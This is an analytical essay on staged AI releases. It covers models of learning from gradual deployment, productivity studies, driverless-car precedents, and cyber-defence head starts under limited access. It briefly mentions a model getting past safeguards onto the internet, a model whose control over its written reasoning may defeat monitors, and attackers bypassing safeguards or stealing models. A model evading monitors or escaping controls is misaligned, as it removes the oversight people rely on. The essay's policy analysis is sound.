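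One remedy is to estimate the trend from people the rollout hasn't reached and subtract it. Cortez and colleagues suggest this for rollouts that end with only a small share of people having access, because many people then remain unaffected. But extrapolating to full release is hardest from those rollouts. The remedy fails if the release affects people without access. In the security example, incidents at companies without the model rose from 10 to 12.5, and subtracting that rise as a trend would remove most of the effect the developer wants to measure.

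### Choosing a model of interference

Three readings can't show whether a quadratic is the right curve, because a quadratic can be fitted exactly to any three. Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, use the stages to choose between models instead. They start with several candidates, such as one without interference and others with different assumptions about who affects whom. They leave out one stage, fit each model to the rest and use it to predict the missing stage. After repeating this for every stage, they keep the model with the lowest average squared error.

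In a simulated advertising market with 1,000 participants, the share with access rose to 50% in five equal steps. The method chose the wrong one of three models in 12.6% of runs. It chose wrongly in 81.2% of runs when half the participants had access throughout, which gave the same amount of data but no change in the share. So the staging provided most of the useful information. But when the simulation also included differences between participants and changes over time, the method chose wrongly in 19.6% of runs, compared with 11% for ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the data from all stages.

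This procedure can find the polynomial's degree, which Cortez and colleagues have to know in advance because it determines how many stages they need. Boyarsky and colleagues applied their procedure to the same kind of simulated data and mostly found the right degree. In the security example, a further stage at 30% access would help to decide between a quadratic and a straight line, because the quadratic predicts 14.8 incidents there and the straight line predicts 13.6.

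A model that predicts every stage well can still fail later. Boyarsky and colleagues point out that if interference appears only when 51% of people have access, a rollout that stops at 50% will not show it. They also assume that each stage lasts long enough for the effects to develop fully. A week may be enough for a new way past the safeguards to spread, but not for firms to change whom they hire.

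Another approach is to give access to whole clusters of connected people at once, so that most interference stays inside a cluster. According to *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024), most earlier methods for handling interference need some knowledge of the network. A developer could use cities as clusters to estimate effects on wages or local prices, so that the trial includes some of the adjustments that a scattered rollout misses. Cities would work badly for cybercrime, since attackers can be anywhere.

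### What studies of AI at work have measured

Economists have used staged rollouts of AI tools to measure the tools' effects. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied the staggered introduction of an AI assistant, using data from 5,172 customer-support agents. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and the quality of their work improved, while the most experienced and skilled worked slightly faster but with a slight drop in quality. Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), a set of notes on the paper, adds that all the agents worked for one company and could ignore the assistant's suggestions. The 15% is therefore the effect of having access to the assistant, whether or not an agent followed its advice.

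This estimate measures the effect on individual workers while some of their colleagues didn't have the tool. It doesn't cover effects on the company or the industry. If customers have a fixed number of problems, agents who are 15% more productive will solve the same number in 13% fewer hours. The company might then cut jobs or shorten its queues, and its competitors might buy the same tool. The estimate could also be slightly wrong for individual workers under full access. For example, if agents with the assistant took on more of the shared workload, they might have made work easier for agents without it, which would make the measured difference too small.

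The results also show how much the choice of first users matters. In a 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices at 34%. A pilot with only novices would therefore have produced an estimate more than double the average gain, while a pilot with only the company's best agents would have found little benefit. In programming, a pilot with novices might instead underestimate the gain. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research by Daniotti and colleagues in which only experienced programmers became more productive, although beginners used AI for more of their code. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for early users without knowing something about the work they do.

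Random assignment removes this kind of bias within the group that takes part. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which gave randomly chosen support agents an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and got better customer ratings, but they didn't resolve customers' problems any better. So even for individual workers, a forecast of "productivity" depends on what the forecaster measures.

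The gap between activity and results is much larger in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. Developers from the same year would have been poor controls because many may have been using AI privately. The table gives the percentage increases in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone.

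| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228.2 | 741.3 | 658.3 | 1,627.8 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 35.9 | 109.1 | 33.6 | 178.6 |
| Projects worked on | 13.6 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 52.9 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 | – | 30.5 |

These sums produce the paper's main result, that AI raised coding activity by about 180% but releases by only 30%. No single group of developers showed the whole increase, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users theirs in 2025. The releases figure also excludes anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting, so it misses people who shipped their first program thanks to AI.

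Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to ship. In their model, each step of production combines the output of the previous step with human effort. If the previous step's output grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of this step grows by a factor of

[*θAᵖ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where the exponent on *A* is also *ρ*.

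Here *θ* measures how much a step depends on the output of the one before, and *ρ* measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The estimates for autocomplete are *θ* ≈ 0.75 and *ρ* ≈ −3, so extra code is a poor substitute for review. With these values applied across the five steps from lines of code to releases, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. A low-degree polynomial generally misses this kind of saturation. But the limit can shift when a new tool helps with the later steps. For supervised agents, the model's predictions for files, commits and requests to merge code were too low by about two thirds.

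Selection and time trends complicate these estimates too. Programmers may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, so they treat the 23% as an upper limit on the bias, well below the 109% for supervised agents. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. A company widening access at the time could easily have mistaken the effect of the new model for an effect of scale.

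These figures measure what adopters produce. To see what reached the public, Demirer and colleagues counted new apps and their use in app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the new apps released each month in 2025 received about as many ratings in total during their first three months as those released each month in 2024, and the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from 79% to 86%. These figures cover a whole market and have no control group, so causes other than AI may have contributed. But unlike the comparisons between developers, they include the effects of apps competing for the same users.

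Demirer, Musolff and Yang suggest that usage may be flat because the additional apps are worse or because people have no more time and attention for apps than before. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. If the problem is quality, a better model could raise usage, but if it is attention, wider access to the model will mostly add apps that few people use.

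## Models of learning from gradual release

A developer planning a rollout has to choose the size of each stage before seeing any results from it. The developer learns more from a larger stage, but a harmful model would then hurt more people. Economists have modelled this trade-off and disagree about whether a society that fears a new technology should adopt it slowly. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether harm stops once people stop using the technology and how much they can learn about it without using it widely.

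### A two-period example

Suppose a developer can release a model in either or both of two periods. The model has a 0.2 probability of being harmful. Each period of full release is worth 10 if the model is safe and −50 if it is harmful. The expected value of one period of full release is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so a developer that expected to learn nothing would never release the model.

But full release in the first period is certain to reveal any harm. If withdrawing the model stops the harm, the developer keeps a safe model in use and withdraws a harmful one, so the second period is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The total is −2 + 8 = 6.

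The developer could instead begin with 10% of users. The expected loss is then only 0.2, but if the model is harmful, the developer finds out just half the time. There is therefore a 10% chance that the developer discovers harm and withdraws the model. Otherwise it releases the model to everyone, including in the 10% of cases where the harm went undetected. The second period is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 3 on average, for a total of 2.8.

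If harm persists after withdrawal, for instance because criminals keep the tools they built with the model, full release is worth −2 in each period, or −4 in total. Staged release loses only another 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, from the harm that 10% of users have already started, and is worth 2.3.

The table adds other versions of the small stage, and a laboratory test that requires no release.

| First period | Total value if harm stops on withdrawal | Total value if harm persists |
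|---|---|---|
| Full release | 6 | −4 |
| 10% release, reveals harm 90% of the time | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| 10% release, reveals harm 50% of the time | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 10% release, reveals harm 10% of the time | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| No release, laboratory test reveals harm 50% of the time | 3 | 3 |
| No release, no test | 0 | 0 |

If harm stops when the model is withdrawn, the small stage is better than full release only if it reveals the harm more than 82% of the time. If harm continues after withdrawal, the small stage is always better than full release, but it has to reveal the harm about a quarter of the time to be better than never releasing the model. Many trials would reveal harm less often than that. In the earlier example of a model that fails once per million queries, a trial of 100,000 queries had only a 9.5% chance of showing any failures.

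In the last two rows, waiting is worth 3 if someone runs a useful test in the meantime and nothing if nobody does. These values are all averages, so a developer that cared more about regret or robustness across scenarios might reject full release even where it is worth 6.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns as time passes. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. For example, they suggest that secondary schools might be unable to get rid of AI even after it had clearly harmed learning.

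If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate *λ*. Each year without one is therefore mildly good news, and the probability *μ* that one is coming falls according to

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

In the numerical example, *μ* starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The formula lowers *μ* to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

Acemoglu and Lensman derive a rule for when a sector should switch. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the rule is

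*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

*N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the rates at which the two improve, and *ρ* is society's discount rate. *D* is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of *N*, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The left side is what the sector gains by using the new technology now. The right side is the chance that a disaster happens and the sector can't switch back, multiplied by everything it would lose from then on.

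Under this rule, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. In the numerical example, damages range from one to five times output, and half of the sectors that have switched are trapped. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, about 3% of sectors would use it after 20 years, and full adoption would take about 40 years.

If it improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption is slower because, in this model, the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. With *ρ* at 4%, raising *g*ₙ from 2.6% to 3.8% multiplies the last term of the rule by seven. A short delay also forgoes little compared with the benefits still to come. Faster improvement slows adoption only when damages are large, and in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, it is a reason to adopt sooner.

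The long delays come largely from the assumption that a disaster takes 20 years to appear. If it took two years, the same rule would lead to full adoption in under 12. The 40-year figure is of little use to a developer choosing between a March and a May release, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions.

Their most questionable assumption is that society learns equally fast whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That may be true of a model's knowledge of nerve agents, which a laboratory can test, but it is less plausible for AI's effects on schools or wages.

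### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption, that only real use reveals harm. In his two-period model, releasing a harmful technology to a share *x* of users reveals the harm with probability *x*. If nothing bad happens, the probability of harm falls from *μ* to

*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*].

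A 10% release without incident lowers a 20% probability of harm only to 18.4%, which is too little to change the decision in the example, so the small stage is a waste. Gans finds that if harm stops on withdrawal, the best first step is always full release or no release. Full release can be worthwhile even for someone who expects it to do more harm than good at first, because of what they learn from it. In the example, one period of full release is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 17%, but over two periods the limit rises to 29%.

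Gans advises that when society can't reverse adoption, people who would have released the technology even with no chance to learn should hold back somewhat. Those who would have kept it off the market without that chance may do better to release a little, provided they aren't too pessimistic.

Gans shows that his results differ from Acemoglu and Lensman's because he assumes a different source of information. When he puts their assumption, which he calls "lab learning", into his own model, the reason to hurry disappears, and if adoption is irreversible there is often a reason to delay. He thinks laboratories work well for products such as drugs, where the same processes operate in the laboratory and outside, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. In schools, for example, AI may make assessment harder and weaken students' motivation at first, but offer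 better ways to learn later. A short test might detect the early harms and miss the later benefits.

In his newspaper column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in development. His model supports this only if the harms are hard to reverse, which he says in the column is likely for AI. If the harms would stop once the AI was withdrawn, the best choice in the model is either a large release or none.

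### How large a test should be

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) allows a small test to be especially informative for its size, which neither of the previous assumptions does. If a release to *κ* people is certain to produce information, a release to a smaller number *m* produces it with probability (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *α* is less than 1. The developer therefore learns more from the first users than from later ones. If *κ* is the whole population and *α* is about 0.3, a 10% release reveals harm half the time, as in the example. As *α* approaches 1, learning becomes proportional to use, as Gans assumes, and as it approaches 0, a few users are enough to produce the information.

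With *α* at 0.3, the best first stage in the example is still full release if withdrawal stops the harm. If the harm persists, the best first stage is release to just under a fifth of users, which is worth about 2.5. *α* must vary between harms. A few dozen testers may discover that a chatbot flatters people, while hundreds of thousands may not discover that it helps one criminal in a million.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, withdrawing an AI model stops its harm, and testing reduces uncertainty without removing it, partly because early effects can differ from lasting ones. They also consider who should decide on tests and releases, since a developer bears only part of the harm it causes and tends to be more optimistic than everyone else. When the risk is high enough to call for a test, the developer tests on more people than society would choose, and afterwards it sometimes releases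 an AI model that society would withdraw.

Taxes don't fix this if developers and regulators disagree about the risks. A developer that expects no damage won't worry about a tax on damage. A regulator could tax predicted damage instead and adjust for the developer's optimism, but the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to lower its tax. Guerreiro and colleagues propose an approval process with two decisions, neither of which requires the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release at once or has to test on a limited group. After a test, it decides between general release and withdrawal.

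This solution is optimal by the regulator's estimate of the risks, because welfare is calculated from that estimate. A regulator that badly misjudges a model's risks would follow the same procedure and get a bad result. Bans on the riskiest uses also depend on prior estimates. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI*, Rebelo argues that such bans aren't enough because even an apparently low-risk algorithm may have very bad consequences.

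Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented the idea, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

### Harms that outlast a release

A single release can cause both kinds of harm. Withdrawing a model stops it from deceiving users, but break-in tools that criminals have already built with it keep working. In the example, staged release is better when the chance that harm persists exceeds about a third. At a 50% chance, full release is worth 1 and staged release is worth about 2.6.

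A developer therefore needs a separate estimate for each serious harm before it can call a release reversible. It also has to account for attackers, who learn from each stage too.

### Automated vehicles as a precedent

In 2017, before much evidence existed, two researchers at the American research organisation RAND applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared letting the public use automated vehicles once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

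| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early introduction saved more lives in every scenario over the long term, and in nearly all of them over the short term.

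Much of this result depends on how the cars improve. In the early scenario, they become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late cars go on sale. This assumes that cars learn by driving, so putting more of them on the road speeds up progress. But Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the user enters how quickly safety improves, and the model calculates only the deaths that follow. If testing alone could have made the cars as safe by 2035, a regulator could have waited until then, with far fewer lives lost to the delay than the second scenario suggests.

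The early cars also have an advantage that an AI model may lack, which is that they are safer than human drivers from the first day. Nobody has to accept a loss in the first period in order to learn. The main danger Kalra and Groves saw was a public backlash. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves warned that deaths in early cars might put the whole technology "on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought the right moment was probably somewhere between slightly better than human and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her husband ran a robotics start-up that was developing driverless vehicles, and said this had not influenced the report.)

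Companies have since followed neither scenario. Waymo has opened its driverless taxi service city by city, a form of staged deployment. The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, a website about the wait for such taxis in Washington, reports that 5 to 15 months passed between Waymo's first tests and its commercial service in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It also lists Waymo's rate of serious injuries as 0.02 per million miles, citing a 2025 paper that covered 56.7 million miles.

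This looks much better than the 10% improvement in the early scenario, but the rate works out to about one serious injury in total, and the website warns against comparing it directly with its figures for other drivers. There is even less evidence about deaths. At the American average of 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.8 deaths over that distance and so have a 46% chance of causing none. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites earlier RAND research which found that proving safety through road tests before deployment would take decades or longer.

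A low injury rate also doesn't confirm the feedback RAND assumed. Testing that requires knowing how the rate changed as the fleet grew, and how much the software would have improved anyway through simulation and supervised driving.

### The debate over iterative deployment

AI developers make a similar argument for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of increasingly strong models and learning from each before releasing the next. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Sam Altman said he expected potentially serious problems with cybersecurity and biology, and that the long-term risks were hard even to imagine. But he believed that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn."

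Proponents of early release can point out that nobody can test for a problem they haven't thought of, while millions of users will run into it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, adds that early release brings forward the gains in productivity. And if developers wait, society's first experience may be with a much stronger model. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the case for early release because it earns its money by shipping products, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

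Critics object that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. All three economic models leave this problem out. The models by Gans and by Guerreiro and colleagues each cover a single technology whose nature stays the same in both periods. Acemoglu and Lensman let the technology improve but treat years without a disaster as evidence about all its later versions.

To include the objection in the example, suppose the developer releases the first model fully and has a stronger successor in the second period. With probability *t*, the successor matches the first model in being safe or harmful. Otherwise, it has a 20% chance of being harmful, whatever the first model was. If *t* is 1, releasing the first model is worth 6, as before. If *t* is 0.5, a successor to a safe model still has a 10% chance of being harmful. Releasing that successor is worth 4, so the whole plan is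 worth −2 + 0.8 × 4 = 1.2. If *t* is below 0.375, the developer shouldn't release the first model at all.

A stronger model may also do more damage. If a harmful successor would cause a loss of 500 instead of 50, the developer would need to be over 90% sure that the lesson also applies to the successor before releasing it, even after a perfect first period.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 give the critics some support. The safeguards OpenAI added after the Hugging Face break-in didn't keep another model off the internet in September, though that could have been an ordinary mistake, which would be little evidence of the model's strength. Astra's greater control over its written reasoning is more worrying, because monitors that worked on weaker models may miss more.

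Some lessons from early releases should carry over to later models better than others. A company that learns how to take reports from outside researchers or withdraw a model quickly can use that knowledge with a model of any strength. A clean record is much weaker evidence if the old model was unable to do the thing people fear. For example, a model that can't find security holes will have a clean record on misusing them, however many people use it.

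Timing also limits what developers can learn from gradual release. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, notes that AI capabilities can advance within months. Harm to schoolchildren's learning might take years to show up, and by then the developer would have released several more models.

Proponents of gradual release can reply that smaller steps between models make each lesson more likely to carry over to the next model. This seems right, and it counts against holding models back for a long time and then releasing a much stronger one. But a developer can take small steps in capability without releasing every model to the public. It could learn some of the same lessons from employees or a few hundred outside users, which would put fewer people at risk, although it would learn less about how criminals use the model.

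## Models of attackers, defenders and rival developers during limited access

Besides teaching a developer about its model, a few hundred outside users who maintain important software can use the model to find and repair security flaws before criminals have anything as capable. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) states the company's plan to give trusted defenders its strongest models before attackers can use such abilities at scale. The plan depends on a forecast of how much defenders can fix in the time they have.

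### A model of the head start

Suppose that widely used software contains *N* flaws which a new model could find. Defenders with access repair a steady proportion of the remaining flaws each month, at rate *r*. The *proliferation lag*, *T*, is the time between one developer reaching a capability and others having it too. If attackers catch up after *T* months, the number of flaws left by then is

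*N* × exp(−*rT*).

In an invented case with 1,000 flaws, *r* is 0.3 under narrow access, so defenders repair about 26% of the remaining flaws each month. Attackers catch up after 7 months. Wider access brings in more defenders but also lets attackers catch up sooner.

| Plan | Repair rate | Lag in months | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | 0.3 | 7 | 122 |
| Wider access, repair doubles | 0.6 | 4 | 91 |
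| Wider access, repair rises by only half | 0.45 | 4 | 165 |
| Wider access, repair doubles but the lag shrinks further | 0.6 | 3 | 165 |

Wider access leaves fewer flaws than narrow access if its *r* × *T* is greater than 2.1, the value for narrow access. With a 4-month lag, defenders must work more than 75% faster than they would under narrow access. If they work twice as fast, the lag must be longer than 3.5 months.

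The lag and the repair rate both depend on how widely access is granted. Adding partners means more people repairing code, but also more accounts that a thief could take over and more chances for rivals to train their own models on the answers. A forecaster who combines the 7-month lag of narrow access with the doubled repair rate of wider access gets 15 flaws, a result neither plan can produce.

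Using the average lag also underestimates how many flaws are left. If the lag under narrow access is equally likely to be 4 or 10 months, the mean is still 7, but the expected number of flaws left is 175, because shortening the lag by 3 months adds more to that number than lengthening it by 3 months subtracts.

Defenders keep repairing flaws after attackers catch up, so the harm also depends on how long the remaining flaws stay open. Dividing the number of remaining flaws by the repair rate gives the total exposure in flaw-months. If each plan's repair rate stays the same, the exposure is 408 flaw-months for narrow access and at most 367 for any version of wider access in the table, so wider access is better in every case. But once the capability is public, the defenders who were excluded can use it too. If repair then runs at the same rate under every plan, the plans return to their original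 ranking by number of flaws left.

### Estimates of the lag

The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. In the invented case, with *r* at 0.3, shortening the gap from 8 months to 5.5, the midpoints of the two ranges, raises the number of flaws left from 91 to 192. The Decoder reports that the open models are also much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

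Other tests give different lags because they measure different skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 in overall capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about six months earlier. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), two security firms found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at discovering flaws. Defenders might therefore have had almost no head start in that one skill.

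One of those firms, Graphistry, suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning its Chinese developer had trained it on their output. The claim is unproven, and the developer didn't respond to Axios. If it is true, access to the two US models helped shorten the lag. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts to distil its models.

AISI's figures also come from a period when companies released most of their strongest models to the public fairly quickly, so the figures may be too short for a model that only vetted partners can use, because rivals have less to copy. But attackers don't have to wait for open weights. They could steal a model, get past its safeguards, or use one that another company has released carelessly. *T* is the time until the first of these routes becomes available.

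Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) forecast that many other companies would have models of the same class as its Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The forecast is hard to score because "many" and "Mythos-class" are imprecise. By August, OpenAI already had a model that looked potentially critical in cybersecurity, but that is only one company, and OpenAI and Anthropic use different scales.

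### Mythos Preview and the repair backlog

Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview in stages, leaving the general public until later. It began Project Glasswing in early April 2026 by giving the model to about 50 organisations, and in June it added around 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that in October the company folded the project into a programme with three tiers of access, each with its own checks on applicants.

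Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Repair was much slower. The clearest record is for open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned this software separately from its partners' work. The May counts of reports and patches in the table come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), which copied them from the company's public dashboard. The November counts come directly from that dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) keeps up to date.

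| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

These counts allow a rough estimate of *r*. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in 5.4 months, while the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to 4,460. If the backlog grew steadily, they patched about 3.3% of it a month, roughly a ninth of the rate in the invented case. At that rate, 794 of 1,000 flaws would remain after 7 months. Doubling the rate and cutting the lag to 4 months would leave 768, so the choice between narrow and wider access would hardly matter. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some patches and some of the reports are false alarms.

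A constant proportion may also be the wrong assumption. Patches came in at about 90 a month over the summer and about 115 a month in the autumn, although the backlog was growing much faster than that. Maintainers seem able to make only a limited number of repairs a month, however many reports they get, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. If they can repair 100 flaws a month, a 7-month head start leaves 300 of 1,000 unrepaired and a 4-month one leaves 600. Wider access then helps only if the new users add repair capacity.

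Organisations that own their code can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers. The choice of defenders given access may therefore affect *r* more than their number.

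Even so, the partners also found flaws far faster than they repaired them. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, 33 organisations and Anthropic's scanning had together found more than 135,000 flaws and produced just over 9,300 patches by October. One patch can close several flaws, so the share repaired could be higher than the ratio of patches to flaws, about 7%.

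Critics use a much lower count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 217 fixes, and Poireault (2026) repeats that figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. It comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and leaves out what partners fixed in their own code. The ledger also differs from the company's dashboard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noticed this in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. Over the next eight weeks the dashboard added 208 and the ledger 15, so anyone estimating *r* from the ledger would get a rate many times lower than from the dashboard. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is disinterested, but Anthropic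 could settle the matter by reconciling its two records.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed. Part of this criticism seems fair, since Garrity reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical where the maintainers had also given a rating, and the maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that highly. The low rate of exploitation is weaker evidence, because attackers would have exploited few of these flaws whether limited access worked or the flaws were never dangerous.

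### From a patch to a protected user

A patch protects nobody until people install it, and Anthropic cautions that its patch counts don't show how many have. Suppose installation takes two months on average after a patch appears, at a constant rate *q* of 0.5. The share of flaws still open to attack after *T* months is then

[*q* × exp(−*rT*) − *r* × exp(−*qT*)] / (*q* − *r*).

Narrow access now leaves 261 of the 1,000 flaws open, and wider access with doubled repair leaves 358. The ranking reverses because the extra defenders write patches faster but others install them no faster, so the shorter lag does more damage.

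Other people may also discover a flaw before it is fixed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will generally publish serious flaws 30 days after telling the maintainer, instead of 90, partly because different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Publication ends the head start for that flaw. By the same arithmetic as before, maintainers would have to work three times as fast to keep the number of flaws still unpatched at the deadline from rising. The shorter deadline is meant to speed up repairs, but volunteers may have no more time to give. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

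### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its Astra model specialised for security work, to selected customers on 5 November 2026. It planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone it had approved for advanced security testing. OpenAI's own results for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, narrow at each step:

- The model flagged 2,308 potential flaws, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.
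- OpenAI reproduced 1,726 of them (some accounts say 1,724).
- It showed that an attacker could exploit 948, of which 588 were previously unknown.
- It had sent maintainers 304 critical findings, with proposed patches.

None of these is a count of repairs. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) repeats a claim that the owners of the affected software had patched everything. That is probably wrong, since ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that other Linux fixes are still in progress. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote a few days later that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that outsiders have verified little of this so far.

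The same model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of flaws after earlier AI searches, including the 271 from Mythos Preview. The stock *N* therefore consists of the flaws that a model of a given strength can find. A stronger model adds to it, so defenders cannot count on working it down to zero.

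OpenAI has also tried to raise the repair rate directly. *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes its project with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which engineers check the findings and help to write patches so maintainers have less to do. In August, OpenAI listed 858 issues and 143 patches that maintainers had accepted, or one patch for every six issues. Its later figures show 1,885 issues and 458 accepted patches, or about one for every four. In Anthropic's open-source record, the share of reported flaws that were patched also rose, from 6% to 12%. But discovery still outpaced repair in OpenAI's project. As the project grew from 41 codebases to 65, the number of issues without an accepted patch roughly doubled, from 715 to 1,427.

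### The case for an adaptation period

The case for defending software is one instance of a broader argument for preparing for dangerous capabilities to spread. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that trying to keep a dangerous capability from spreading is a losing strategy, because the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability keeps falling. She proposed preparing during the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first models with a capability and its wide availability. Bernardi and colleagues had argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm from a capability at a given level of availability, alongside efforts to control who has it. In the head-start model, both proposals call for governments and companies to raise *r*, because they can't count on a long *T*.

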